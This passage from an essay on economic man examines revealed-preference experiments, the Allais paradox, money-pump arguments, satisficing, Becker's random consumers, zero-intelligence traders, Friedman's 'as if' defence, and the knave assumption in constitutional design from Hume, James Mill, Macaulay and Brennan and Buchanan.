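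Maximising does not imply goodwill either. Andreoni and Miller gave 34 of the students further decisions in which the division of tokens was fixed and they could choose only what each token was worth, from nothing to ten cents. At the full value, one division gave the student $1 and the other person $13. Eight of the 34 lowered the value when they were behind, giving up some of their own money so that the other person would get less. Four of those eight still made choices that fitted a stable set of preferences, although not one in which more money is always better.

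These were small sums, divided in one sitting by people who had studied economics. Consistency is not guaranteed when there is more to choose from. Andreoni and Miller cite an earlier study by Reinhard Sippel, who offered people eight goods, from Coca-Cola to video games, and found that 95% of them violated GARP. (Researchers have since run similar tests on language models, as in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023).)

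### The charge that maximising is a truism

These results leave a defender of economic man with a dilemma. If utility means money, the model predicts that everyone keeps every token, but 136 of the 176 students did not. The model was right about nearly all of them if utility means whatever function fits a person's choices, but then, as Stigler feared, it would also have been right if they had all given everything away.

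Macaulay made the same complaint in his 1829 attack on James Mill, before anyone had defined utility in this way. He wrote that the only universal truth about human motives is that people act from self-interest, and that this is true only because it has no content. One man skips dinner to add a shilling to a fortune of a hundred thousand pounds, another goes into debt to give balls, and a third risks his life to save an enemy. If all three acted from self-interest, the principle means only "that a man had rather do what he had rather do". An observer can infer from a man's actions what he thinks his interest is, but can't use the principle to predict what he will do. Macaulay accused Mill of getting readers to accept the principle in this empty sense and then reasoning as if people wanted only what they could get by plunder and oppression.

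Some of the model's leading defenders have admitted that this happens. Brennan and Buchanan (1985), in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, wrote that the critic of *homo economicus* may find "that his quarry has disappeared, only to reemerge in another guise". A critic points to something a wealth-maximiser would not do, and the defender changes the utility function and says that only the structure of preferences matters, not their content. Brennan and Buchanan conceded that the model has trouble with people who vote in large elections, volunteer to defend their country or pay income tax voluntarily. They kept it anyway, as a useful fiction for comparing sets of rules.

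The same move appears in arguments about weakness of will. The philosopher Jan Lester holds that people always act on their strongest desire, so a smoker who says he would be better off without the next cigarette is insincere. Frederick (2013), in *Adversus Homo Economicus*, replies that some smokers beg their friends to keep cigarettes away from them, which would be odd if they were only pretending. Lester could avoid this objection by counting anything a person aims at as a desire, but, as Frederick says, his claim would then be only that people aim at what they aim at.

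Macaulay's charge is decisive against any explanation of a single choice. Hudík's reply, that people can make inconsistent choices, works better for claims about many choices, and most of the random choosers failed GARP. But he conceded that a defender can reinterpret such failures. One way is to redescribe the options. If cheese for guests and cheese without guests are different goods, the shopper's choices in the two weeks no longer conflict. The theory rules out any set of choices only if the economist decides what counts as the same option before looking at them.

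The best way out of the dilemma is to fit the utility function to one set of choices and then use it to predict another. Andreoni and Miller did this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game for two players. Each earns more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate. The preferences they had estimated implied a cooperation rate between 6% and 22%, and the rate in an earlier experiment of theirs was 20%. Players who cared only about money would never cooperate, at least if they knew the payoffs and never expected to meet again. But the range is wide, and payoffs are not all that people care about. In two other studies, which used stricter procedures to keep the givers anonymous, people gave away only 9% and 15% of the money, compared with 23% in Andreoni and Miller's study when a token was worth the same to both students.

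### The Allais choices

Expected utility is a stronger theory than ordinal utility, so it is easier to refute. The French economist Maurice Allais found a famous counterexample in the early 1950s. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of a hundred numbered tickets decides the prize, and people choose first between lotteries 1 and 2 and then between 3 and 4:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
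|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people choose 2 over 1, because they don't want to risk ending up with nothing when they could have had $2,400 for sure. They then choose 3 over 4, because they will probably get nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. No expected-utility maximiser can do both. If $0 has utility 0, choosing lottery 2 implies

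$$u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.66\,u(2400)$$

which simplifies to $0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500)$. Choosing lottery 3 implies exactly the opposite. The two pairs differ only in the last column, where the prize is the same whichever lottery the person picks, so by the independence axiom it shouldn't affect the choice. Someone who maximised average winnings would choose 1 and 3, each of which is worth $9 more on average than its rival.

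A defender can say that $0 is a worse outcome in lottery 1 than in lottery 3, since it comes with the regret of having turned down a sure $2,400. If regret counts as part of the outcome, the contradiction disappears. People may well feel this way, but redescribing outcomes like this could excuse any violation. Lara Buchak and other philosophers have instead weakened the independence axiom to let people give extra weight to the worst possible outcome. People with such preferences still rank all lotteries consistently, so they maximise something other than expected utility.

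### Money pumps

Economists and philosophers often reply to such findings that people who violate the axioms are making a mistake. Their main argument for transitivity is the money pump. In an example from Gustafsson (2022), *Money-Pump Arguments*, an academic in 1955 has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. She would rather have an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one because it has more prestige for slightly less pay, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges her $20 for each change of contract. After three changes she has her original offer back and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

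If she knows the dean's plan, she can stop him. She sees that if she accepts the associate post she will pay to return to the full professorship, so she stops at the assistant post, which she prefers to the full professorship less the bribes. Gustafsson therefore has the dean reverse the order. The dean first offers to end the meeting for $20 and let her keep the full professorship. If she refuses, he will offer the associate post, and if she refuses that, the assistant post. If she refuses everything, she keeps the full professorship and pays nothing. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would take the assistant post at the last step, so at the step before she would take the associate post to avoid it. Her first choice is therefore between the associate post and the full professorship less $20. She prefers the professorship, even at that price, so her foresight leads her to pay for a post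 she already had.

The argument assumes that she ignores her earlier choices and looks only at the options still open. Someone who could plan to refuse all three offers and stick to the plan would lose nothing. The argument also depends on a view about which differences between outcomes a rational person may care about. Otherwise she could say that a full professorship she had paid for needlessly was a different and worse job. Thornley (2023) stresses in *There are no coherence theorems* that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they rest on assumptions of this kind, which may be false.

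Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, adds that the classic argument covers only cycles of strict preference. It doesn't apply to someone who is indifferent between A and B and between B and C but prefers A to C, although these preferences also violate transitivity. And even a sound money pump would show only that people ought to have consistent preferences, whereas an economist who wants to predict behaviour needs to know whether they do.

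### Options that people cannot compare

Completeness is harder to defend than transitivity. In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. Suppose someone has job offers from a law firm and an orchestra and prefers neither. If she were indifferent between them, an extra £500 from the law firm would make her prefer that job. If she still has no preference after the raise, she wasn't indifferent, and her preferences are incomplete.

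Blume, Easley and Halpern report a common defence in *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009): "people, in the end, make choices". Someone choosing between jobs will take one, and an economist who defines preference as choice will record that she preferred it. But if she more or less tossed a coin, the record is wrong and may not help predict what she would do next time.

Gaps can also lead to loss. Suppose she gives up the law job for the orchestra, and then gives up the orchestra for the same law job at £500 less. Neither exchange goes against her preferences, but she ends up with something worse than she started with. Thornley answers that she can adopt a policy of never choosing anything she ranks below an option she has already turned down. This policy would have stopped the second exchange, and it never requires her to act against her preferences. Gustafsson objects that the better-paid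 law job is gone by then, so it is a sunk cost and should not affect what she does. This objection seems too strict, since remembering what she has given up does her no harm and prevents a loss.

If gaps in preference are rational, then a rational person need not be a maximiser in the economist's sense. She can avoid every option that is worse than another one available, but there may be no option that she ranks highest, and no single utility function represents her preferences. Some theorists represent her with a set of utility functions instead, and count her as preferring one option to another only when every function in the set assigns it higher utility. However, Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proves that gaps over a rich enough range of options cannot be combined with both the independence axiom and another plausible principle. Under that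 principle, nobody should prefer one gamble to another unless they prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second.

### Simon's satisficing

The American social scientist Herbert Simon thought the main difficulty was more practical. In papers published in 1955 and 1956, he argued that people rarely know all their options, cannot work out all the consequences and have limited time. A chess player, for example, plays the first move she finds that seems good enough, rather than ranking every possible line of play. Simon called this satisficing. A satisficer has an aspiration level, takes the first option that meets it, and lowers or raises the level if acceptable options prove too hard or too easy to find.

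One of his examples was someone selling a house who sets an acceptance price and takes an offer that beats it. Economists can reply that this is what a maximiser would do if waiting is costly. Suppose one offer arrives each week, equally likely to be anything from £100,000 to £200,000, and each week of waiting costs £2,000. The seller should set the price $r$ at which the expected gain from one more offer equals the cost of waiting for it. In thousands of pounds,

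$$\frac{(200 - r)^2}{200} = 2$$

so $r$ is 180, and she should accept the first offer above £180,000.

But to find that price she must know the range of offers, how likely each one is and what waiting costs. Learning this takes time too, and she would need another calculation to decide how long to spend on it. At some point she has to stop calculating and settle for a figure that seems reasonable. Simon's seller might base her figure on the price a neighbour got.

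An observer can sometimes tell the two sellers apart. If the cost of waiting rises to £8,000 a week, the maximiser immediately lowers her price to £160,000. The satisficer keeps hers until several weeks have passed without an acceptable offer.

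## How the model produces general laws of behaviour

A maximising house seller lowers her price when waiting becomes more expensive, whatever she plans to do with the money. Economists want many conclusions like this, which apply to people in general and give at least the direction in which their behaviour will change. Mill set out a method for reaching them in the essay that defined economic man. Later economists made the method mathematical, and then found that some of its best-known results depend less on people's rationality than on their budgets and the rules of the market.

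### Mill's argument for leaving things out

Mill began from the fact that no two cases are exactly alike. Two bakers who raise their prices after a bad harvest have different families, rivals and tempers. A rule that included all of these details would cover only one baker, so a general rule must leave some circumstances out.

Mill thought it was hopeless to try to learn which circumstances matter in large social questions by comparing cases. To test whether tariffs make a country richer, someone would need two nations with the same resources and the same policies on everything except trade, and he didn't expect two such nations ever to exist. Economists now run experiments on many smaller questions, but they still can't assign tariffs to countries at random.

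Mill proposed instead to study one motive at a time and correct for the others afterwards. He called this the *a priori* method, by which he meant reasoning from an assumption. The assumption itself came from experience, because people can learn by observing themselves and others what the desire for money inclines them to do.

His comparison with geometry applies to the corrections too. A surveyor can use Euclid's theorems with a small correction, which grows as the real lines depart further from Euclid's definition. But the comparison makes the economist's corrections look easier than they are, because a surveyor can see how thick his lines are, while an economist often can't tell how strongly other motives are acting.

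Mill compared the "disturbing causes" that upset economists' predictions to friction. Engineers at first allowed for friction by guessing, then learned its laws and could calculate it. Mill expected economists to do the same with disturbing causes. Suppose wages are £20 a week in one town and £25 in the next, and an economist predicts that workers will move. Some stay because moving is expensive. This cause works through the desire for wealth, so the economist can add it to the theory. Others stay because they are fond of their neighbours, which is a matter for a different science. Mill warned that someone who knew only economics would fail when applying it to cases like theirs.

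The economist's law therefore describes a tendency. Mill did not count a rising balloon as an exception to the law of gravity, because the earth still pulls on it while the air pushes it up harder. Similarly, the higher wage still attracts the worker who stays at home, but something else outweighs that attraction.

A law without exceptions is hard to refute, since an economist whose prediction fails can always say that something interfered. Mill's safeguard was to compare predictions with records of what happened. He thought a mismatch might reveal a neglected cause, or even show that the premises were inadequate, and he warned that people easily mistake the neatness of a system for evidence of its truth. But the safeguard works only if the economist can identify the interfering cause independently of the failed prediction. Otherwise, citing a cause such as "fondness for neighbours" does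 not explain why the prediction failed.

The method also assumes that motives combine as forces do, each keeping its own effect when others are present. In *A System of Logic* (1843), Mill contrasted this with chemistry, where hydrogen and oxygen combine into water, which has the properties of neither. He argued that social causes combine like forces. But if an offer of money weakened someone's sense of duty, adding up the separate effects of money and duty would give the wrong prediction.

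### What follows from a change in price

Modern economists mostly use the method to study the effects of changes. They assume that a person's goals stay the same, without specifying them, then alter a price and work out which way behaviour must move.

Take a shopper with £20 a week, when apples and pears cost £1 each. She buys 12 apples and 8 pears. The price of apples then rises to £2, and her employer raises her pay to £32, which is just enough for her to go on buying the same basket. Here are three of the baskets on which she could spend exactly £32:

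| Basket | Cost at the old prices | Cost at the new prices |
|---|---|---|
| 12 apples and 8 pears | £20 | £32 |
| 14 apples and 4 pears | £18 | £32 |
| 9 apples and 14 pears | £23 | £32 |

She could have bought the second basket before the price rise and had £2 left over, but she chose the first. If she is consistent, she will not choose the second now. The same is true of every basket with more than 12 apples, since each would have cost less than £20 at the old prices. She couldn't afford the third basket before, so she may well switch to it. The economist can conclude that she will buy 12 apples or fewer, without knowing what she does with them.

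The general proof is short. Let $p$ and $x$ be the old prices and basket, and $p'$ and $x'$ the new ones. The pay rise makes the old basket just affordable, so $p' \cdot x' = p' \cdot x$. Consistency requires $p \cdot x' \ge p \cdot x$, because otherwise she turned down $x'$ when it was cheaper. Subtracting the second relation from the first gives

$$(p' - p)\cdot(x' - x) \le 0$$

If only one price changes, the quantity of that good can't move in the same direction as its price. Economists call this the compensated law of demand. It doesn't determine how much the quantity changes, so the shopper might still buy 12 apples or might buy none.

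Without the pay rise, even the direction is uncertain. Suppose a household needs 20 meals a week and has £30. A bread meal costs £1 and a meat meal £2, and the household prefers meat, so it buys ten of each. If bread meals rise to £1.50, it can afford 20 meals only if they are all bread. The household rationally buys twice as much bread because bread has become more expensive. Economists call such a product a Giffen good. Giffen goods are rare, but in 2008 Robert Jensen and Nolan Miller reported that very poor households in the Chinese province of Hunan ate less rice when a subsidy made it cheaper.

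To rule this out, an economist can assume that people don't buy more of a good when they become poorer. This is usually safe, but it is an assumption about what people want, which the model was supposed to leave unspecified.

### Shoppers who choose at random

In 1962 the American economist Gary Becker asked how much of the law of demand depends on rationality at all. As Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker’s Irrational Consumer*, explains, Becker imagined consumers who pick a point on their budget line at random, with every point equally likely. If pears still cost £1, such shoppers buy the following numbers of apples:

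| Price of an apple | Money to spend | Possible number of apples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | £20 | 0 to 20 | 10 |
| £2 | £20 | 0 to 10 | 5 |
| £2 | £30 | 0 to 15 | 7.5 |

In the last row, the shoppers have enough extra money to afford the old average basket of ten apples and ten pears. Average demand falls when the price rises, with or without the extra money. The random shoppers obey a stronger law than rational ones, because on average they never treat anything as a Giffen good.

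Peck (2004) notes that Becker also considered people who act from inertia and try to keep buying what they bought before. Someone who always buys 15 apples and 5 pears for £20 has to stop when apples reach £2, because £20 then buys at most ten apples. The higher price makes some of the old choices impossible, which lowers average demand however people choose among the rest.

The result holds only for averages. About a quarter of the random shoppers with £20 would buy more apples after the price doubled. Like Andreoni and Miller's simulated choosers, most would also contradict themselves over a series of decisions. Yet with two goods, the shoppers' average choices satisfy the weak axiom, the simplest revealed preference axiom. A downward-sloping demand curve for a whole town is therefore very poor evidence that its residents maximise.

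### From one shopper to a whole market

Becker's shoppers have fixed amounts of money. In a whole economy, people earn their money by selling something, so their incomes depend on prices. This makes a maximiser's behaviour much harder to predict.

Imagine an apple grower with 20 crates of apples and a pear grower with 20 crates of pears. Each wants to eat as much fruit as possible but insists on equal amounts of the two kinds. Pears cost £1 a crate and apples cost $p$. The apple grower's crop is worth $20p$ and the pear grower's is worth £20, and a pair of crates, one of each fruit, costs $p + 1$. Their total demand for apples is

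$$\frac{20p}{p+1} + \frac{20}{p+1} = 20$$

Suppose one grower has 20 crates of apples, another has 20 crates of pears, and both want apples and pears only in pairs, one crate of each. If pears cost £1 a crate, the two growers together demand exactly 20 crates of apples whatever apples cost, so supply equals demand at every price. When apples also cost £1, each grower ends up with ten pairs, while at £3 the apple grower has 15 and the pear grower five. Both are perfect maximisers, but an economist who knows everything about their tastes still can't predict the price.

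If the growers chose at random, as Becker's shoppers do, then on average the apple grower would keep ten crates of apples and the pear grower would buy $10/p$. Average demand would then fall as the price rose and match supply only at £1, whereas maximising does not give a definite price in this market.

The example is a special case, but in papers published between 1972 and 1974 Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that the problem is general. They studied excess demand, written $z(p)$, which is the amount of each good that people want in total minus the amount they already have. If everyone maximises and has well-behaved preferences, $z$ has three properties:

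- It has no sudden jumps as prices change.
- It stays the same if all prices rise in the same proportion.
- The value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they want to sell, so $p \cdot z(p) = 0$.

Under Debreu's version of the theorem, these three properties are the only general restrictions on total excess demand. For any function with these properties, there is a population of maximising consumers, with as many people as there are goods, whose total excess demand equals that function at all prices not very close to zero. Total demand for a good can therefore rise with its price, or rise and fall repeatedly, and supply may equal demand at many different prices.

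The theorem shows that economists need more than maximising to rule out such markets. It doesn't show that real markets behave like this, because the theorist can invent whatever people are needed to produce the strange shape. To rule such markets out, it is enough to assume that when one good becomes more expensive, people always want more of every other good. The two growers don't behave this way, and this is again an assumption about what people want. More information about individuals also helps. In 1996 Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed that an economist who knows each person's income, as well as prices and total supplies, can test whether a market fits the theory.

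### Random traders in an auction

Becker's argument did not explain where prices come from. In *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, Langlois (2009) recounts the economist Israel Kirzner's objection that Becker had not got rid of rationality, because his consumers still took market prices as given. If the people who set prices also acted at random, it is not obvious why prices would settle anywhere near the level at which supply equals demand.

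Shyam Sunder found an answer by accident. After the stock market crash of 1987, which many people blamed on computer trading, he taught a course in which business students wrote programs to trade against one another. The students asked to compete against a program of his. Sunder (2022) recalls in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* that he and Dhananjay Gode wrote one with a single line of code, which named prices at random. A market of twelve copies performed so well that they spent months looking for a mistake in their software.

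Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, compared markets of these programs with markets of people. Their market was a double auction, in which buyers can call out bids and sellers can call out offers at any time, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an offer. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, describes the design. Each market had twelve traders, and prices could run from 1 to 200. Every buyer had a private value for each unit, and every seller had a private cost. Gode and Sunder tried five patterns of supply and demand and measured efficiency, the traders' total gain as a share of the maximum possible.

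| Traders | How they chose prices | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate business students | By their own judgement | About 99% |
| Constrained programs | At random, but never at a loss | About 99% |
| Unconstrained programs | At random from the whole range | No more than about 90% |

The constrained programs had no memory, did not learn and did not try to get a good price. They did well because the ban on losses makes their random bids informative. Suppose two buyers value a good at £10 and £6, and two sellers can supply it at costs of £2 and £8. The largest possible gain is £8, when only the first buyer and first seller trade. If the £6 buyer gets the cheap unit and the £10 buyer the expensive one, the gains are £4 and £2, and efficiency is 75%. But the first buyer bids at random up to £10 and the second up to £6, so the first bids higher 70% of the time. The auction gives priority to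 the highest bid, so it usually favours the buyer who values the good most.

Gode and Sunder also calculated the expected efficiency of a simple market in which one buyer and one seller ought to trade and the other traders ought not to. It never fell below about 80%, however many other traders there were. Random traders do worse in some settings. For example, Ladley reports that efficiency dropped when they could trade in several linked markets.

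Gode and Sunder concluded that the high efficiency came from the market's rules, not from the traders' motives or intelligence. They described the ban on losses as a budget constraint that the market imposes. In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat reject this description. An auctioneer can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but he doesn't know what the good is worth to her and has no reason to care if she overpays. A buyer who never bids above her own value shows a small amount of rationality. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* likewise finds that these traders improve their utility without maximising it.

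Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that prices in the random markets settle down. The typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the constrained programs and 1.70 for human traders. A program that used past trades to estimate how likely others were to accept its price came much closer to the humans, at 1.74. Gjerstad and Shachat compare the random market to a grain exchange where the price of a contract swings between $371 and $736 in a day and does much the same the next.

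These objections are right, but traders can still make almost all the available gains from trade without maximising, which is the most surprising part of the finding. They do need enough sense to refuse a loss, and they need to learn if prices are to become steady.

### Friedman's "as if" defence

These results bear on the best-known defence of economic man, a 1953 essay by the American economist Milton Friedman, *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (reprinted as Friedman, 1966). Friedman argued that it was pointless to complain that people do not really maximise, because the only relevant test of a hypothesis is to compare its predictions with experience. He thought that every useful theory leaves out most of the facts, so its assumptions are bound to be false as descriptions.

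Friedman's most famous example was an expert billiard player. An observer could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that he knows the laws of mechanics and calculates every angle. Nobody thinks he does this, but he would not be an expert if his shots were very different from the ones such calculations would produce. Friedman claimed that firms similarly behave as if they knew all their costs and the demand for their products and chose the most profitable output, even when their managers set prices by habit or rule of thumb.

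Friedman did not require the desire for wealth to be a real part of anyone's motives, as long as the predictions were accurate. Mill would not have gone this far. He accepted that the economist's picture of man was incomplete, but he thought it should differ from the truth only as a part differs from the whole, and he called reasoning from circumstances unlike any real ones "mere trifling".

The main reply is that economists can check only a few of a theory's predictions but want to rely on others. The philosopher Daniel Hausman compared Friedman to someone who insists on judging a used car by a road test alone. A road test can't cover every journey the buyer will make, so a sensible buyer also looks under the bonnet. The same applies to the billiard player. If someone replaced the balls with heavier ones, a player who calculated his shots would adjust at once, while one who relied on practice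 would miss for a while. To predict the next game, an observer would need to know which kind of player he was.

Becker's result makes this reply stronger. If random shoppers and maximising shoppers both buy fewer apples when the price goes up, we can't tell from a fall in sales which kind they are. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* traces how economists have used the random model both to test rational choice theory and to support "as if" arguments for it. Friedman knew that many hypotheses will always fit the same evidence. His example was a tax that raises a product's price by exactly the amount of the tax, which is consistent with both competition and monopoly. He recommended choosing between such hypotheses by how simple they are and how much they predict. Random choice is a strong competitor on simplicity, at least. Maximising has an advantage when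 the two theories predict different things about individuals, as they do for the students who divided tokens in Andreoni and Miller's experiment.

### Where competition and custom decide

Friedman also argued that firms whose managers did not act more or less like maximisers would lose money and disappear. If so, the predictions succeed because of the firms' surroundings, not their managers' psychology. The philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn developed this idea in a 1994 article, "Rational Choice and Social Theory". According to Protevi (2016), *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*, they held that rational choice theory is most credible where scarcity severely limits what people can do.

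Suppose one baker wants money for a yacht and another wants it for a convent. If customers can easily walk to a rival, both bakers must cover their costs, and neither can charge much more than the other. When flour becomes more expensive, both raise their prices. An economist can make the same prediction about any baker in their position, whatever the baker wants the money for. Satz and Ferejohn thought that competition for votes similarly makes political parties more predictable than individual voters. They also cited the political scientist James Scott's work on peasants who live close to starvation and avoid risk even when a gamble would bring in more on average, because one bad harvest could kill them.

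Competition explains why economic man can be a useful model without being realistic, and also why its usefulness is limited. A bakery that ignores its costs will close, but a shopper who buys too many pears faces no such penalty. A baker with no rivals can keep prices low out of kindness or close early to go fishing. The theory therefore works best for people who have the least choice, and its success there doesn't show that it describes how people think in general.

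Gillig (2017), in *J.S. Mill and the Universality of the “Desire of Wealth”*, argues that Mill treated the desire for wealth as a universal cause in 1836 but later came to see it as a product of particular societies. In *A System of Logic*, Mill complained that English economists took for granted habits found only in Britain and the United States. On the Continent, he wrote, even shopkeepers might care more about their ease or vanity than about profit. By 1848, in *Principles of Political Economy*, he had made competition the condition for economics to be a science. Economists can find laws for rents, wages and prices only where competition sets them, because they cannot deduce those set by custom from the desire for wealth.

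Gillig slightly overstates the change, since Mill's 1836 essay already confined economics to activities in which wealth is the main aim. But Mill later found many exceptions within those activities. He distinguished the competition the law permits from the competition people engage in, and from 1852 he wrote that costs of production determine prices only where competition is "free and active". British booksellers and professional men were free to undercut one another, but custom set their prices and their colleagues put pressure on anyone who broke it. Mill thought that custom and ideas of fairness usually set prices in shops outside the large cities, and that competition only occasionally disturbed them. He also came to believe that most British workers would have earned less if their employers had taken full advantage of competition.

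## Designing rules as if everyone were self-interested

Economists who forecast prices need a model that fits most people most of the time. People who write constitutions, contracts and tax laws worry about the few who would exploit a loophole, because they can do a great deal of damage. Rule-writers may therefore write as if everyone were purely self-interested, while believing that most people are not. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic statement of this policy, the knave assumption, in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741).

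### Hume's maxim

Hume adopted a maxim from earlier political writers: when designing a government, "every man ought to be supposed a knave" who has no aim but his private interest. He argued that a good constitution makes that interest serve the public. Without one, citizens can rely only on their rulers' goodwill, which he thought was no security. Alexander Hamilton later borrowed the phrase, as the National Constitution Center points out.

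Hume found it odd that a maxim could be "true in politics" and "false in fact", and he offered two explanations. The first was that people behave worse in groups, because someone who cheats for his party can count on its approval and soon learns to ignore his opponents' complaints. The second was majority voting. If 60 of 100 senators vote for their own interest, the senate decides as if all 100 had done so, and Hume thought self-interest would always sway the majority. Both explanations are claims about how politicians behave, so his maxim is partly a prediction.

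Hume then applied this principle to a case that seemed to contradict it. The House of Commons controlled taxation and could have used this to strip the crown of its powers one by one, but it had not. Hume argued that the crown had many well-paid offices to give away, so most members stood to lose if the Commons took over. But he thought the crown also needed help from "the honest and disinterested part of the house", so even his own example did not rest on self-interest alone.

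### James Mill's proof and Macaulay's reply

James Mill treated the assumption as a law of human nature and tried to deduce the best constitution from it. The argument, in Encyclopædia Britannica's *Government*, runs as follows:

1. People need government because anyone who is strong enough will take what he wants from others.
2. Becoming a king doesn't change a man's nature, so a king will rob his subjects if he can, and so will an aristocracy. Their desire for wealth and power has no limit, so they will leave their subjects a bare subsistence and rule by terror.
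3. The people as a whole have no interest in robbing themselves. But they can't govern directly, because constant meetings would leave no time for work.
4. Sharing power between king, nobles and people won't work either, because two of the three will combine against the third.
5. The people must therefore elect representatives who are powerful enough to check the rulers. The representatives will also abuse their power unless something makes their interests the same as the people's.

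Mill's evidence for the second step was the cruelty of English gentlemen who owned slaves in the West Indies. He argued that if even these men were cruel when nothing checked them, anyone would be.

His remedy for the problem in the last step was short terms of office. A representative profits from bad government while he is in power and suffers from it afterwards as an ordinary citizen. Suppose he can take £500 for each year in office, but the bad laws he passes will cost him £50 a year for the 30 years after he leaves, or £1,500 in all. Misgovernment is then profitable over a five-year term, which brings him £2,500, but not over a two-year term, which brings him only £1,000.

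Macaulay answered with a proof of the opposite. He took his main premise from another of Mill's articles, on jurisprudence, which said that hardly anyone can endure to live with more than a certain amount of disapproval from other people. He reasoned:

1. No ruler will do anything that causes himself pain.
2. The disapproval of the people causes rulers pain.
3. The people disapprove of everything that hurts them.
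4. Therefore no ruler will do anything that hurts the people.

Macaulay wanted to show that James Mill had looked "only at one-half of human nature". Anyone who looked only at the other half could prove that kings need no checks at all, a conclusion Macaulay did not believe. The truth depends on how strong each motive is. Mill would be right about kings if people would brave their neighbours' hatred for sixpence, and nobody would need a government if people preferred mild approval to any amount of wealth. Real people fall somewhere in between, and we cannot deduce where from a single motive. John Stuart Mill's method of studying one motive at a time has the same weakness unless the theorist later adds the other motives back, which his father never did.

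The historical record also counted against the proof. Hundreds of absolute princes had reigned in Europe over the previous two centuries, and Macaulay doubted that any of them had reduced his subjects to the condition Mill described. Mill admitted that the absolute king of Denmark governed well. Mill concluded that experience was divided and that theory had to settle the matter, whereas Macaulay thought that facts contradicting a theory were evidence against it.

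Macaulay also attacked the remedy using Mill's own assumptions. Representatives who can overpower a king can also vote to extend their terms from one year to ten, or for life. Parliament had done something similar in 1716, when it raised its maximum term from three years to seven. If everyone in power is a knave, nobody will enforce the short terms. Liberty Fund's *Mill-Macaulay Debate on Government* presents the dispute as partly about whether Mill's worst-case view of rulers is compatible with his faith in representative democracy.

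James Mill's argument about self-interested rulers works better as advice to reformers than as science. John Stuart Mill wrote in his *Autobiography* that his father should have defended it by saying that he was arguing for parliamentary reform, not writing a scientific treatise on politics. A reformer has good reason not to rely on a king caring about public opinion, because a king who doesn't care could do enormous harm. But that reason depends on how much harm a king could do, and James Mill had argued only about what rulers would certainly do.

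### The same model for shopkeepers and ministers

Brennan and Buchanan made the argument about harm, along with several others, in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*. The first of the others is that a theorist should use the same model of people in markets and in politics. An economist who assumes that firms seek profit and officials seek the public good will conclude that officials should run more things, but only because the assumption guarantees that result. The argument is fair, but it doesn't show that the shared model should be economic man, since a theorist could be equally consistent by assuming that everyone seeks the public good.

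Using one model everywhere is also a problem. Kornhauser (2002), in *Virtue and Self-Interest in the Design of Constitutional Institutions*, points out that institutions affect who joins them and perhaps what their members come to want. The Franciscans, with their vow of poverty, presumably attract different recruits from the Jesuits, and a government that hands out jobs as political favours gets different officials from one with a professional civil service.

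Brennan and Buchanan also expected institutions to attract particular kinds of people, but the worst kind. If a government auctions a monopoly, the highest bidder will probably be whoever plans to exploit it most. Similarly, they argued, the people who fight hardest for political office will be those who most want power over others. This is plausible for some offices, but how strongly an office attracts such people depends on its powers, its pay and how candidates are chosen, all of which the designer of a constitution decides.

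Brennan and Buchanan's analogy with a building contract is more persuasive. A customer who has to pay a builder a large sum in advance asks about his reputation and hires him only if she thinks he is honest. She doesn't expect him to cheat her, but she still pays a lawyer to draw up the contract as if he were a rogue, because it will matter only if he turns out to be one. In the same way, they say, someone who wants rules that turn private interest to public benefit should ask how the rules would work if people had only private interests.

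But strict rules have drawbacks. Brennan and Buchanan discuss a proposal, popular in the early 1980s, to add a balanced-budget requirement to the United States Constitution. Such a rule would stop careless politicians from overspending, but it might also stop far-sighted ones from steadying the economy in a slump. Brennan and Buchanan accept that assuming self-interest strengthens the case for the stricter rule, so they need a reason to favour that rule more than the evidence about politicians would justify.

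### Why the average person is the wrong model

The reason they give is that people who behave worse than average do more harm than people who behave better than average do good. Their example is a monopoly. Suppose a firm is the only seller of a product that costs £2 a unit to make, and buyers will take $q$ units at a price of

$$p = 10 - q$$

The best output is eight units, because the eighth is worth exactly £2 to its buyer. A public-spirited firm charges £2 and sells all eight. A firm that wants the largest profit maximises $(p - 2)q = (8 - q)q$, so it sells four units at £6. Some buyers who would have paid more than the cost of production then go without. The value lost is the area of a triangle,

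$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(p - 2)(8 - q) = \tfrac{1}{2}(p - 2)^2$$

| Firm | Price | Units sold | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-spirited | £2 | 8 | £0 |
| Charges the average price | £4 | 6 | £2 |
| Profit-maximising | £6 | 4 | £8 |

If half of all monopolists are public-spirited and half maximise profit, the average loss is £4. But a designer who imagines a typical monopolist charging the average price of £4 will expect a loss of only £2, and may decide that monopoly isn't worth preventing. The loss grows with the square of the markup, so using the average price understates the harm done by the profit-maximisers. To get the right answer from a single imaginary firm, the designer must suppose that it charges about £4.83. Designers choosing rules should therefore assume that people are more self-interested than they are on average.

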